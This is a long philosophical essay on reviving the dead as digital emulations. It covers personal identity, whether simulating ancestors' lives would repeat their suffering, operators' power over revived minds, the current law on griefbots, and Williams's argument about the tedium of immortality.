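People forget and misremember a great deal without becoming someone else, so a revival doesn't have to be perfect to bring back the same person. If Martin had a thousand memories and a scan lost fifty of them, he would be in roughly the position of someone recovering from an illness that affected their memory.

Now suppose that there is no brain, and that an operator recovers 600 memories from Martin's own diaries and guesses the other 400. If half of the guesses are correct, 800 memories match. That is 80 percent accuracy if only similarity matters, but 60 percent if the memories have to come from Martin. The 200 wrong guesses become false memories, which may be worse than gaps. A man who falsely remembers a quarrel with his brother may refuse to see him, whereas a man who knows he has forgotten his brother can ask about him. The operator should at least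 tell the revived man which memories were guesses.

Some supporters of branching identity suggest that a successor should keep at least half of the original's psychological structure. Any such cut-off is arbitrary near the line. The bigger problem is that human minds have so much in common that Martin's neighbour, a different person, may already share more than half of his psychological structure, including his language and knowledge of how doors work. A sensible threshold would have to be based on what set Martin apart, and give more weight to memories of his children than to memories of his first car's colour.

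Perhaps there is no threshold and survival comes in degrees, a possibility Chalmers mentions but finds counterintuitive. It is hard to imagine waking up as 60 percent of yourself, but easier to understand how 60 percent of what Martin cared about in surviving could be preserved. This second idea is closer to Parfit's way of thinking.

Deliberate changes raise the same question. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that revivers would work hard to get a person exactly right and then immediately start improving her so that she could cope with the future. They suggest that reviving her already improved might be simpler. However, that could break her continuity with the person who died. Chalmers thinks that a person can survive even a complete overhaul if it happens gradually and each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before. If he is right, the operator should revive Martin as he was and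 let him change afterwards.

### What the dead want and what the bereaved want

In another version of Turchin's example about Bob and John Smith, Bob has narrowed his dead friend's name down to Smith or Simpson. He flips a quantum coin to choose between them and creates John Simpson. Bob is partly satisfied, because Simpson fits everything he remembers. But Smith wanted to live again himself, and he has not been revived in this branch of reality.

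Martin's widow might be in Bob's position. If she had outlived him and met a reconstruction that laughed at the right jokes, she might feel less lonely, whether or not it was Martin. Turchin and Chernyakov compare an extreme case of this to a man who looks for a new girlfriend like the last one, but better. A stranger with the right sense of humour would not help Martin himself. Turchin and Chernyakov expect a dead person to care more about identity than about exact traits, but a person can act on that preference only by leaving instructions before death.

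Most widows would want their husband himself to have more life, and would be upset to learn that they had been living with someone who matched him only by chance. But if Martin's widow mistook such a person for Martin, she could be comforted even though he had not been revived. This is a reason not to let relatives be the only judges of whether a revival has worked.

### If the revived is someone new

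Even if the sceptics are right and neither emulation is Martin, the man in Lima could still be conscious, because being conscious doesn't depend on being identical to anybody in the past. He could feel pain, dread and homesickness, and he would miss Martin's wife even though he had never met her.

Chalmers argues that such a man would be conscious. He imagines circuits gradually replacing the neurons in a brain, during which consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade or stay. It would be bizarre if replacing one tiny component switched it off. If it faded, the patient would keep insisting that he saw a bright red apple when he saw almost nothing, and would be completely wrong about his own experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely stays. This isn't a proof, because a follower of Searle could accept the fading, however strange. The argument also doesn't address whether the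 man would be Martin, and it applies equally to a reconstruction full of wrong guesses.

Doubts about identity may therefore weaken the case for reviving Martin and make it unclear whether anyone could blame the emulations for what he did, but they don't make it acceptable for an operator to hurt the emulations. If somebody tortures both emulations, there are two victims, whether or not either of them is Martin.

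## Would recreating the dead mean repeating what they suffered?

An operator who rebuilds a dead person by simulating her life may hurt her long before the revival is complete. Suppose the woman of 1900 had lost a four-year-old son to scarlet fever. Grief changed how she treated her other children, what she wrote to her mother and whether she still went to church. The operator needs to reproduce these changes to get her mind right, and the surest way is to simulate the boy's death and have her watch it. If functionalism is true, the simulated mother and son both really suffer.

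Scanning a preserved brain avoids repeating the person's suffering, because the tissue already contains the effects of their past. But nearly everyone who has died left no brain to scan.

### Running history again

Turchin sets out the resurrection simulation as a procedure of six steps:

1. An AI collects all the data it can about the past, starting either with the first writing, around 3000 BC, or with the much better records of the twentieth century.
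2. It simulates history from known starting conditions towards known outcomes. Homer, for instance, has to write the *Iliad*. The AI may also work backwards from the outcomes.
3. Whenever a simulated person dies, it records the state of their mind.
4. It skips moments of unbearable suffering and writes in only their results.
5. At the end of the run, it has approximate models of most people's minds as they were at death.
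6. It moves these minds into a second simulation, an afterlife that at first looks like the one each person's religion promised. There it gradually tells them the truth and improves their minds so that they can cope with the new world.

Taken literally, the third step would bring many old people back with dementia, so the operator would sometimes need an earlier recording.

Turchin also considers a version in which people have living bodies, so even Searle would have to agree that they could suffer. They would grow up on something like the set of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know his whole life is a television programme, while tiny robots steered them through history. Turchin thinks one solar system would have enough room.

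### How much pain would a faithful run contain?

In 2022 the Population Reference Bureau, an American research organisation, estimated that about 117 billion humans had ever been born. About 8 billion were alive, which leaves 109 billion dead. Records from many past societies suggest that about a quarter of babies died before their first birthday and nearly half of children died before adulthood. If those rates held for most of history, a faithful simulation of all human history would include roughly 50 billion child deaths.

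If each of the 109 billion deaths involved only one day of severe pain, the total would be about 300 million years, not counting any other suffering, such as that caused by famine or slavery. Starting the simulation in 1900 would greatly reduce the total but leave out most of the dead.

The philosopher Barry Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, points out that the sum of human happiness is immense too, and that most people are glad to have existed. The inhabitants of an accurate simulation would feel the same, so he asks whether it might even be wrong not to create them. This argument is reasonable for people who lived long enough to be glad, but it is much less convincing for the billions who died in infancy, such as a baby who died of dysentery at eight months.

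Turchin's afterlife could compensate the baby with thousands of good years. But the operator would still need a reason to give the baby dysentery, and such reasons are hard to find for babies. An eight-month-old has few memories to recover, so the operator could grow a child from the same DNA in the afterlife and skip the illness. In the simulated past, a mindless character could replace the baby when it fell ill. The baby's mother would still grieve, because her later life depends on that grief.

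### Skipping the worst moments

Turchin proposes to skip only pain so extreme that most people never experience it, such as dying in flames, so that the gaps won't affect most people's identity. In *Back to the Future*, a paper on past suffering, he defines unbearable pain as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would lead a person to rationally choose suicide. One night of toothache doesn't qualify, and he counts the pain of childbirth as normal. A simulation that followed his rule would spare people the pain of burning to death, but would keep most of the hunger, illness and bereavement in history.

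The operator could often leave out a death with little loss of accuracy. If a man died in a fire, his last ten minutes had almost no time to shape his character, so the operator could record his mind just before the fire reached him. Someone who survived torture at twenty and lived to seventy is a much harder case, because fifty years of nightmares, friendships and political opinions may depend on the torture.

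For him, the operator would have to insert a memory of agony that nobody had undergone. Nothing known about memory rules this out. Psychologists have persuaded healthy adults to remember childhood events that never happened, such as getting lost in a shopping centre, and Dainton imagines brain implants that make someone believe he is an experienced pilot. Recalling the memory could still hurt the revived man each time, so the operator would also have to treat the trauma after copying it.

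The harder problem is knowing what to write. In a 2019 talk, Turchin suggested turning off experience when the pain is too strong and just calculating its results. A formula can give the value of £100 after 50 years at 3 percent annual interest, about £438, without calculating the balance for each year. Nobody knows of a formula like that for a brain. If the only way to learn what ten hours of torture did to the man is to calculate every state his brain passed through, the calculation is itself an emulation of a man under torture. A functionalist has to say that he suffers, even if the operator looks only at the final state.

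A less detailed calculation might avoid repeating the suffering. A doctor can predict, without simulating the burn, that a badly burned child will fear fire. But that prediction covers only the usual effects of a burn, not whether this particular child blamed her brother for knocking over the lamp.

Turchin acknowledges that if the AI could predict people's later mental states without running a simulation, there would be no need to simulate humanity at all. His plan therefore needs shortcuts that are accurate enough to skip a few terrible hours but not a lifetime. Even then, small errors would add up with each skipped episode, so the people who suffered most would come back least like themselves. If each skipped episode preserved 99 percent of what matters about a person, about 90 percent would be left after ten episodes and only 13 percent after 200.

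Turchin also suggests skipping a painful episode and choosing its outcome at random. For example, a man may have to decide after a night of toothache whether to pay for an implant, and there is no record of what he chose. Simulating the whole night would predict his choice, but he would have to go through the pain again. A quantum coin toss would spare him that, and Turchin hopes that if the result is wrong in this branch of reality, it will be right in another. He accepts that this reduces suffering by making the copy less faithful, and that anyone who wants an exact immortal copy will have to go through all the pain of their life again. He adds that not everyone would agree to that, even for paradise.

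### Turning the pain down

Instead of skipping the toothache, the operator might halve the pain. But a man in mild discomfort might go back to sleep and keep the tooth, so his simulated life would begin to differ from the real one. To prevent this, the operator would have to make him groan, lose his temper and beg for a dentist as though he felt the full pain.

If the simulated man has all the effects of full-strength pain, in his thoughts as well as his behaviour, then by the functionalist definition he is in full-strength pain. An operator who relies on functionalism to claim that the revived are conscious therefore can't remove the agony and keep all its effects. Some of the effects must be removed too, so the revived man will have had a milder past than the man who died. He might well be happier, and he might still be the same person if a mind can survive that much editing, but the simulation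 would lose some of the fidelity that was the reason for running it.

The operator could generate finished minds directly instead of simulating lives, but most of those minds would be inconsistent, as MakoYass objected. Turchin's fix is to randomise the events of a simulated life, but then somebody has to live each of those lives. MakoYass had also pointed out that most real histories were "pretty miserable", so the simulated lives would repeat that misery. They could also add new suffering, because where records are missing, a random event could give the woman of 1900 a bereavement that she never had.

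### Does the same pain count twice?

The operator might argue that a second run adds nothing because the original woman has already suffered all this. Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) examines whether that could be true by considering how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. There are two on the view he calls Duplication, and one on the view he calls Unification. If Unification is right, the second brain is just another physical basis for an experience that exists anyway.

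Bostrom first defends Duplication by considering the moral consequences of Unification. If Unification were true, making a copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to it. Torturing someone would also be less bad if an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. He adds that the universe is quite likely infinite, and that random processes in an infinite universe would produce every possible human brain state somewhere. If Unification were also true, nobody could cause any pain or pleasure, because every experience would already exist.

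His other main argument is that if identical experiences merged into one, measurements such as the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang would no longer be good evidence. Astronomers measure that temperature at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some observers have faulty instruments and read 3.1. Astronomers can trust the lower figure because far more observers get it, but merging identical experiences would remove that advantage in numbers.

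Under unification, whether a person is conscious also depends on the brain states of distant strangers. Bostrom describes a brain that starts producing experience at 10:32 p.m., when it enters a state that has never existed before, and stops at 10:34, when it enters one that has already occurred somewhere else.

Bostrom could find only one published defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. Surgeons swap matching pieces until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of the brains, you would not seem to have moved, yet all your matter would now be at the other end. Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there were two identical streams of experience throughout, whichever brain we say moved.

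On a mailing list, Bruno (2008) called Bostrom's moral argument "wishful thinking", since a theory can have terrible consequences and still be true. He held that ethics would still matter even if all experiences occur, because some histories are common and others rare relative to where a person is now. That answers the charge that nothing would matter, but it relies on counting how common experiences are, which is close to what Duplication was supposed to allow. Bruno's objection doesn't affect the argument from evidence, which doesn't rely on ethics.

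Even if Unification were true, it would rarely help the operator, because it would apply only if the simulated woman's experience were exactly like the original's. A reconstruction from letters and bones would soon differ from the original, so her second bereavement would be a new one.

Engineers often run important calculations on several processors at once to catch errors. Bostrom argues that two whole computers running the same simulation produce two streams of experience if each could carry on independently. On this view, an operator who ran the woman's grief on three separate machines as a safeguard would triple it. He argues that doubling each tiny component within one machine doesn't create a second stream if the signals rejoin after every step, because a single logic gate is too simple to feel anything. Where unreliable insulation partly separates the two halves of a machine, Bostrom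 thinks there may even be a fractional number of experiences.

### Is it wrong to simulate one's ancestors?

Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed ancestor simulations because we might be living in one. Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, predicts that a future society will very likely have reasons to build them in large numbers and will overcome any ethical and legal obstacles. In an email to other scholars, *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation* (2006), he says the simulations could be used for nostalgia, historical research, testing new kinds of AI and backing up civilisation in dangerous times. None of these uses is meant to benefit the people inside. Jenkins also expects the simulators to stop each run at around 2050, when its inhabitants would learn to build their own simulations. Stopping a run would kill everyone alive in it unless somebody saved their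 minds.

A resurrection simulation at least aims to help its inhabitants, so a better comparison is a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient. The surgeon may cause pain without consent because the patient would otherwise die and would probably agree. Many people would probably accept reliving a toothache in exchange for a second life, but a concentration camp survivor might refuse to relive the camp, and nobody can ask her before the simulation begins.

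Dainton is certain that a world of perpetual, pointless torment would be abhorrent, but he doesn't think ancestor simulations are obviously wrong. One objection is that a simulated life is worth less than a real one. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that few people would plug themselves permanently into a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, because the machine would live their lives for them. Dainton answers that this applies only to passive simulations, in which a program dictates every thought and choice. In an active, shared simulation, people make their own decisions and affect one another, so he sees no reason why the lack of a material world should make their lives much less valuable.

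A resurrection simulation falls between the two. Its inhabitants would think for themselves until they departed from the historical record, and then the AI would correct them, for example by changing Homer's mind if he decided to take up farming.

Dainton takes more seriously the objection that simulators deceive people who believe their world is real. He notes that a simulation doesn't have to involve deception. This one does, because a medieval farmer who knew he was inside a computer would not live the life the operator is trying to recover.

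Recreating the dead also conflicts with the hope of ending suffering altogether. HedWeb, a website that argues for abolishing suffering through biotechnology, includes the objection that our descendants might reintroduce it by simulating their ancestors. A civilisation that had ended suffering would have to decide whether recreating the dead justified bringing it back.

Some philosophers have used the idea that we live in a simulation to defend God. Believers often explain cruelty by human free will, but that doesn't seem to explain earthquakes and cancer. Dainton suggests that if we live in a simulation, whoever set it up may have freely chosen to include these things, so God would not be directly responsible. The universe outside the simulation might also contain proportionally much less pointless suffering. David Kyle Johnson developed this answer to natural evil in 2011, and Dustin Crummett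 later defended a version of it.

The argument requires God to have good reasons for letting simulation operators cause suffering, as the older free-will defence does for murderers. It doesn't excuse the operators, because it shifts the blame for earthquakes from God to whoever programmed them. A benevolent operator would need the other traditional defence, that the suffering is necessary for some greater good. That would be true only if there were no gentler way to bring the dead back.

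### Copying the moment after the pain

Turchin also has a plan for suffering that has already happened. He once heard screams from a burning apartment where a young girl, trapped by barred windows, burned to death. In *Back to the Future*, he proposes that a benevolent AI could still rescue her.

The plan divides her life into observer-moments, or brief states of experience. In the original history, one moment in the fire is followed by another. The AI creates 1,000 other versions of that next moment, in which she remembers the fire but the pain has stopped. Turchin assumes that a later moment is hers if it contains a memory of the earlier one, whether or not the earlier one caused it. He also assumes that she should reason as if she were equally likely to become any of the successors. Only one of her 1,001 successors is still burning, so her chance of relief is 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9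 percent. The AI repeats this for each further moment in the fire and gives every rescued girl a long and happy life.

The AI could do the same with fewer copies. If it made one relieved copy of her each second, her chance of still being in the original fire would halve each time, falling to 1 in 1,024 after ten seconds. The AI wouldn't know exactly who had suffered, so it would have to create successors for every possible sufferer. Turchin would divide this work among benevolent AIs in many universes, each making minds at random, much as in his plan for resurrecting everyone.

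In the earlier version, *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, the AI copied the painful moment itself 1,000 times before relieving it. Turchin admitted in the post that this increased the total suffering 1,000 times, and tried to excuse it by discounting very short pains. One commenter answered that a tenth of a second of agony is a tenth as bad as a second of it. Turchin then changed the plan so that the AI copies only the moment after the pain, and he later wrote that reviewers had been right to reject the original.

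The revised plan adds less pain but doesn't remove any. If the fire lasted 300 seconds, there are 300 seconds of burning with or without the AI. Another commenter argued that the person who suffered still suffered, and that making happy people who resemble her is no better than making other happy people. Turchin agreed that the AI can't reduce the number of moments of suffering, but said it gives each one an immediate way out. He compared the relief to an angel telling a cancer patient that her disease has gone.

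But one successor always stays in the fire. She remembers the previous second as clearly as the others do, and the low odds of being there don't lessen her pain. If a later moment has to be caused by an earlier one to belong to the same person, the 1,000 others are different people with memories of a fire. It is then hard to see why the AI should give anyone such memories when it could create people without them.

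The cure also depends on Duplication, because a thousand identical girls outweigh one only if identical experiences count separately. Under Unification they would count as one, unless the AI made each slightly different. It is therefore inconsistent to excuse a second run of history because repeated pain doesn't count, while relying on repeated relief to cure the suffering in the first run.

Turchin himself warns that the plan could use up most of the matter in the universe, and that a small mistake in a machine for copying people in agony could create the suffering it was meant to cure. He says nobody should make an AI carry out the plan until the AI is superintelligent and has proved its benevolence, and that the AI should then decide for itself whether the plan is good.

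Turchin's alternative is to send a microscopic robot back in time through a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel through space and time. Its descendants would hide in people's brains and switch off pain when it became unbearable. If time travel were possible, this would prevent the suffering. But a wormhole near the Earth would destroy the planet, so the robot would have to arrive far away and travel here. Turchin also concedes that it would save the past of some similar world instead of ours.

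## How would the revived live, and who would control them?

Suppose the woman of 1900 wakes in a sunlit bedroom simulated on somebody else's computer. A man by her bed tells her that the year is 2300, that her children died long ago, and that she is safe. She can't check any of this. The man, the sunlight and the date all come from the computer's operator, who could also have programmed her to feel that the man is honest.

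### What the operator can do

Most of the operator's powers over a revived person have innocent uses. Pausing her protects her during a power cut, and speeding her up lets her learn a new language in a morning. But if she runs 1,000 times faster than the outside world, an operator who goes home for a two-day weekend leaves her alone for five and a half years. If she runs 1,000 times slower, a century passes outside in about five weeks of her life, and everyone she has met there may be dead.

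Copying can hurt her too, even when the operator means well. Suppose the operator wants to find the gentlest way to tell her that her children are dead. It makes 100 copies of her, tries different words on each and keeps the one who takes the news best, who will remember a tactful conversation. It deletes the other 99, who spend their last hours grieving.

The operator could also edit out the grief, and she might be grateful. But her gratitude would prove little, because the operator could have written that too. For the same reason, an inspector who found no complaints on the machine would learn almost nothing about how the people on it were treated.

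The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The revived woman is more exposed than the slave, because her operator could also rewrite her memories. The operator may also retire, go bankrupt or sell the machine. If the machine passes to a new owner every 50 years, and each owner has a 1 percent chance of being cruel or negligent, the chance of at least one bad owner is about 18 percent over 1,000 years and 63 percent over 5,000.

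Rules would help protect a revived person if somebody other than the operator enforced them. Inspectors could read records that the operator can't alter, and a court could order the operator to let her move to a rival's machine. She couldn't check for herself whether she was free, because even a mathematical proof would reach her through the operator's software, and a dishonest operator could edit her mind so that a false proof looked valid.

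She would be safer if she could leave the machine. In *Your Digital Afterlives* (2014), the philosopher Eric Steinhart considers "promotion", in which the people who run a simulation copy its inhabitants into their own world. With a body in the operator's world, she could walk out of the building, ask a stranger what year it is and find a lawyer. The operator would still have built the body, so someone independent should inspect it.

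### Waking up centuries late

David Shaw's *Cryoethics* (2009) lists a revived patient's lack of surviving friends or family among the objections to cryonics. Francesca Minerva also takes such worries seriously in *The Ethics of Cryonics* (2018) but is broadly sympathetic to the practice. People who lose everyone in a war sometimes build good lives elsewhere, and most of them are glad to have survived. But refugees often find others who speak their language and remember the same places. The woman of 1900 would need such people too, which is a good reason to revive families and neighbours together.

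She would also lose her standing. If she had been the best midwife in her district, she would wake up knowing less about medicine than a child. The gradual mental upgrades that Turchin plans for the revived would help her catch up. She could refuse them, but she would have little choice if she couldn't follow a conversation or hold a job without them.

A revived person also has to learn that she is a reconstruction. Suppose she asks to see a picture of her dead son, and the operator admits that none survives and that the face she remembers is a guess. She may wonder whether her love for him is a guess too. Hiding this from her makes her first weeks easier, but she might discover it later and never trust anyone on the machine again.

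People who make griefbots already choose what the dead will be like. Muldoon's *Should AI be allowed to resurrect the dead?* describes Roro, a young woman in China who had a difficult relationship with her mother. After her mother died, Roro built a chatbot of her and made it gentler and more attentive than her mother had been. This helped Roro, and there is no reason to think it hurt the chatbot. But if a mother recreated this way were conscious, her daughter would have chosen her character, and she wouldn't remember her own side of their quarrels.

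Muldoon also mentions the American company You, Only Virtual, which builds a bot from a dead person's conversations with one friend or relative. A conscious bot of a woman might know how she spoke to her daughter but not how she spoke to her husband. Soha's *"Hồi sinh" người chết bằng AI* reports that Sun Kai, an executive at the Chinese avatar company Silicon Intelligence, kept his mother's avatar off the internet because he wanted her to stay the mother he remembered instead of one who kept up with the news. If the avatar were conscious, his decision would cut her off from the world after her death.

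### Exhibits, comforters and debtors

The people who pay for a revival will usually want something from it. Historians might want to interview the woman of 1900, and a museum might want to show her to schoolchildren. In 1897 the explorer Robert Peary brought six Inuit from Greenland to the American Museum of Natural History in New York, where scientists studied them. Four soon died, including the father of a boy named Minik. Museum staff kept the father's bones and staged a burial to comfort Minik, who had nowhere else to go and learned of the deception years later.

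A widow who pays to revive her husband may have a kind motive, wanting his company, but he may find that he no longer wants to be married or that he can't bear her grief. If the operator can edit him, the easiest way to keep the customer happy is to make him want to stay. National Magazine's *The right to stay dead* makes a related complaint that griefbots succeed commercially exactly when they fail the family. A company that charges by the month has no financial reason to help a widow say goodbye, because she would then stop paying.

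Revival could also leave her in debt. Suppose the woman of 1900 wakes up owing $200,000, a little less than Alcor now charges to preserve a whole body, and can save $10 a day after paying for the computer she runs on. Without interest, she would clear the debt in about 55 years. At 2 percent interest, she would be charged $4,000 in the first year and save only $3,650, so the debt would grow forever. The economist Robin Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em* (2016) that competition among copied workers would push their wages down close to the cost of running them, in which case she might save nothing.

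If a person revived in a simulation owes a loan she never asked for, a fair court should cancel it. But her creditor would also run the computer she lives on, and could switch her off before she reached the court.

### People who never agreed

Cryonics patients usually choose to be preserved. Ole Martin Moen argues in *The Case for Cryonics* (2015) that even a small chance of success is a reason to favour the practice, which makes sense for someone who wants more life and signs a contract to get it. The woman of 1900 never made that choice. A doctor may treat an unconscious stranger without asking, but has to stop if the patient wakes up and refuses. Reviving the woman would be easier to defend if she could likewise refuse further upgrades, leave, and perhaps end her life.

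Her son, who died at four, was too young to agree to revival. Parents normally decide for a child of that age. But if she has refused revival for herself, the operator has to leave him dead, bring him back as an orphan, or wake her against her will to look after him. Somebody also has to let him grow up, since a griefbot of a child can stay four years old and grieving parents might prefer that. The boy would need a guardian who could overrule both his parents and the operator.

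### People who refused

Turchin would honour some refusals. If someone objected to being simulated at all, a mindless character would take their place in simulations of other people's lives. This would work for a man who once sold a woman a hat, but much less well for her husband. His replacement would have to argue with her, comfort her and surprise her for thirty years, and a program able to do that might well be conscious. The operator would have to accept a less accurate simulation of the wife or risk creating something very close to the husband, despite his refusal.

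For people who wanted to die, Turchin proposes more intrusive methods. He thinks future technology could solve most of their problems, such as unrequited love, humiliation or severe pain. That is plausible, and many people who survive a suicide attempt are later glad to be alive. For extreme cases, he suggests splitting the person into two personalities, one with the parts that want to live and one with the parts that want to disappear. The operator would then turn off the second personality.

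This assumes that a person's conflicting wishes can be separated as if they belonged to two people. A patient who refuses chemotherapy may be terrified of dying, but doctors don't override his refusal for the sake of the part of him that is afraid, because he felt that fear before he decided. Nearly everyone has some wish to live, so this method could turn almost any refusal into consent. The revived man would also lack whatever led the original to refuse, perhaps including his religion or his loyalty to a dead wife. He might be happy, but it is doubtful that he would be the same person.

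Turchin also argues that some refusals of revival are self-defeating. If a woman refuses because she fears being revived by a hostile AI, her refusal would deter benevolent operators, but the hostile AI would ignore it. He concludes that benevolent operators should work out what she would want if she understood this, rather than take her refusal literally.

Suppose a dead woman had refused revival, and ten benevolent operators and one hostile operator would each revive her once. If the ten respect her refusal, the hostile operator's share of her copies rises from one in eleven to all of them. But the hostile operator tortures one copy either way, and that copy's pain is no worse because ten happy copies don't exist. Turchin's argument works only if the dead woman is bound to wake up as one of the copies, so that extra good copies improve her odds. If she can stay dead, refusing adds no torture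 and means missing ten good lives, which she may reasonably not want.

Turchin aptly compares resurrection to building in a historic city, where getting permission can be harder than construction. But he hopes a future AI will solve the legal and ethical problems, and the same AI might also be the operator that needs permission.

### A heaven that matches expectations

Turchin proposes waking people in the afterlife their religion promised and only then teaching them the truth. The aim is kind, since someone who died expecting angels might panic on waking among computers. He compares the teaching to being at school again.

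But the disguise would make the operator more powerful. If the woman believes she is in heaven, she will take the operator for God or God's messenger. She may pray aloud, and the operator will hear her. If a figure in white then offers to improve her mind, she will hardly feel free to refuse. An operator who uses the disguise should therefore not ask her to consent to anything important until she knows who is asking.

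The plan also works badly for people who expected something worse. Many Catholics of 1900 expected to suffer in purgatory before reaching heaven, and some people expected hell. The English poet William Cowper was convinced for the last decades of his life that God had damned him. An operator who matched Cowper's expectations would wake him in hell, and explaining his situation gradually would not spare him the initial suffering.

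Turchin argues for matching people's afterlives to their religious expectations, on the grounds that these express their preferences about immortality. But expectations and preferences can be opposites, as they were for Cowper, who expected hell and dreaded it. Turchin doesn't discuss this case. The operator should go by what people hoped for instead of what they believed would happen.

Even that rule wouldn't settle how to wake Cowper. If he woke in heaven, he might think there had been a mistake and wait in terror for somebody to correct it. He would probably be less frightened by a plain room, a calm companion and the truth as soon as he asked for it. The operator wouldn't have to impersonate God, and the same welcome would suit most other people.

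### Who controls the dead today

Nobody has yet revived a conscious person, but people already make imitations of the dead, and whoever pays often decides what the imitation is like. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* notes that a user can replicate a dead person on the chatbot service Project December for $10. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes an elderly woman asking an AI imitation of her son, on a tablet, to remember to call her. Nobody had told her that he had died in a car accident a year earlier.

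Relatives can also decide what an avatar of a dead person says in court. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in 2021. His sister, Stacey Wales, wrote a statement for an avatar built from family photographs and a YouTube video, and showed the avatar to the judge at the killer's sentencing in 2025. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) reports that Wales left out anything she wasn't sure her brother would say, including any request for a particular sentence. The judge gave the killer ten and a half years, more than prosecutors had asked for. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction but overturned the sentence, holding that the trial court had made a "fundamental error" by relying on the avatar video.

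Wales seems to have been careful, but nobody could ask Pelkey whether she had got him right. The classicist Kathleen Coleman, who spoke on a panel with Wales, objected that no one is completely predictable. The appeal gave a remedy to the man who shot Pelkey, because the law treats an unfair sentence as a wrong to the defendant, but the court didn't have to decide whether anyone had wronged Pelkey.

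American law mostly deals with imitations of the dead through the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name and likeness. MultiState's *Digital Replica Legislation in 2026 Expands Right of Publicity* (2026) reports that many states pass this right to a dead person's estate for 10 to 100 years, depending on the state. Federal proposals such as the NO FAKES Act would generally make a person's voice and likeness a kind of property that heirs can inherit. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026) cautions that ordinary people may have less protection than celebrities, especially against private copies that nobody sells, such as a griefbot that a widower keeps on his laptop.

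*The Law of Digital Resurrection* (2025), by the legal scholar Victoria Haneman, argues that the law has yet to recognise a "digital right to be dead". The right would belong to the dead person rather than the heirs, who may want the griefbot or the money from it.

The law has similar gaps in other countries. *Grief Bots and Your Digital Estate* (Barilli, 2026) finds no specific law on griefbots in England and Wales. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't cover the dead, although member states can make their own rules. In an article carried by ThePrint, the Australian legal scholar Wellett Potter points out that a bot may gradually stop resembling the dead person, and that it isn't clear what the bereaved could do if this happened. *Who Owns the Dead?*, by Pacheco da Silva and colleagues, argues that the law of personality assumes a living person, and that platforms use this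 gap to claim rights over the imitations through their contracts.

China has the largest industry and has moved fastest to regulate it. *The law of digital afterlife* (Cheng, 2025) examines the dead person's portrait right under the country's Civil Code, which lets close relatives sue over misuse. In April 2026 the internet regulator published draft rules on "digital humans". They would cover avatars like the one described in AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026), which has the face and voice of Zhang Xinyu's father, who died of cancer. In September the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines under which making a recognisable avatar or voice clone without consent infringes a person's rights (Newsgd, *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination*).

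Separate rules on chatbots that offer ongoing emotional companionship took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules forbid companies to offer virtual family members to minors, which seems to rule out offering a child a griefbot of their dead mother. They also require companies to warn users who become dependent and to let people leave a conversation easily.

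On the same day, two of China's largest chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, shut down the characters their users had made. Soha, citing AFP, reports that many of Doubao's more than 8 million characters imitated dead relatives. Global Times' *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* reports that Doubao gave users until 15 October to export their data before it was permanently deleted. One company's decision therefore ended many imitations of the dead at once, and the users who had made them could do little except save the files.

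### What those rules would do to a conscious person

None of these rules was written for somebody who could suffer. The table applies a few of them to a conscious woman running on an operator's machine. The rules are described by MultiState, by Latham & Watkins, and by the lawyer Xiangxiang Ma in *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026).

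| Rule | Whom it protects | Possible effect on her |
|---|---|---|
| In many US states, the estate controls commercial use of a dead person's likeness | Heirs | She needs her heirs' permission to earn money with her own face |
| Chinese companion services must tell users that they aren't talking to a real person | Users | The operator must tell her visitors that she isn't real |
| Users of those services can delete their chat history | Users | A visitor can erase some of her memories |
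| A provider can close such a service after giving notice | Users | She dies on the closing date unless someone exports her |
| Under China's draft, providers must remove a digital human that poses a serious risk | The public and the person imitated | The operator deletes her for a risk that somebody else created |

These rules are sensible for chatbots, but deleting an unauthorised avatar is not a good remedy if the avatar is conscious and could be a victim too. A legislature could fix this by declaring conscious emulations to be persons, but followers of Searle would oppose the law, and no test could prove them wrong. As a precaution, Anders Sandberg proposed in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) that we assume an emulation may have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treat it accordingly. This rule would protect someone revived from a brain scan, but it is less clear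 how it applies to a woman rebuilt from letters, because there is no scanned brain to compare her with.

She would also have to persuade a court that she is the woman who died. Her heirs would have inherited her property and the rights to her likeness, so they would have good reason to argue that she is somebody else.

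## Would an unending digital life become unbearable?

Even if the woman of 1900 has a kind operator, her family has come back with her, and a court accepts that she is herself, she still has to fill her time. An emulation doesn't age, and with good backups she might live for a million years. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "The Makropulos Case" (1973) that anybody who lived long enough would find life intolerable.

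### The woman who stayed 42

Williams took his example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos, or EM, is the daughter of a sixteenth-century court physician who tested an elixir of life on her. She is now 342, having stopped aging at 42. She has become bored and indifferent to everything, so she refuses another dose and dies.

Williams thought EM had run out of categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living, such as wanting to see a child grow up. Other desires are conditional on being alive anyway. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, gives the example of dental work, which you may want if you are going to live but wouldn't go on living to have.

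The argument is a dilemma:

1. A person's character limits which experiences she can care about.
2. If the woman keeps her character, she will eventually have had all of those experiences, and nothing will give her a reason to go on.
3. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, the later life will have too little to do with what she now wants from surviving.
4. Either way, she has no good reason to want to live for ever.

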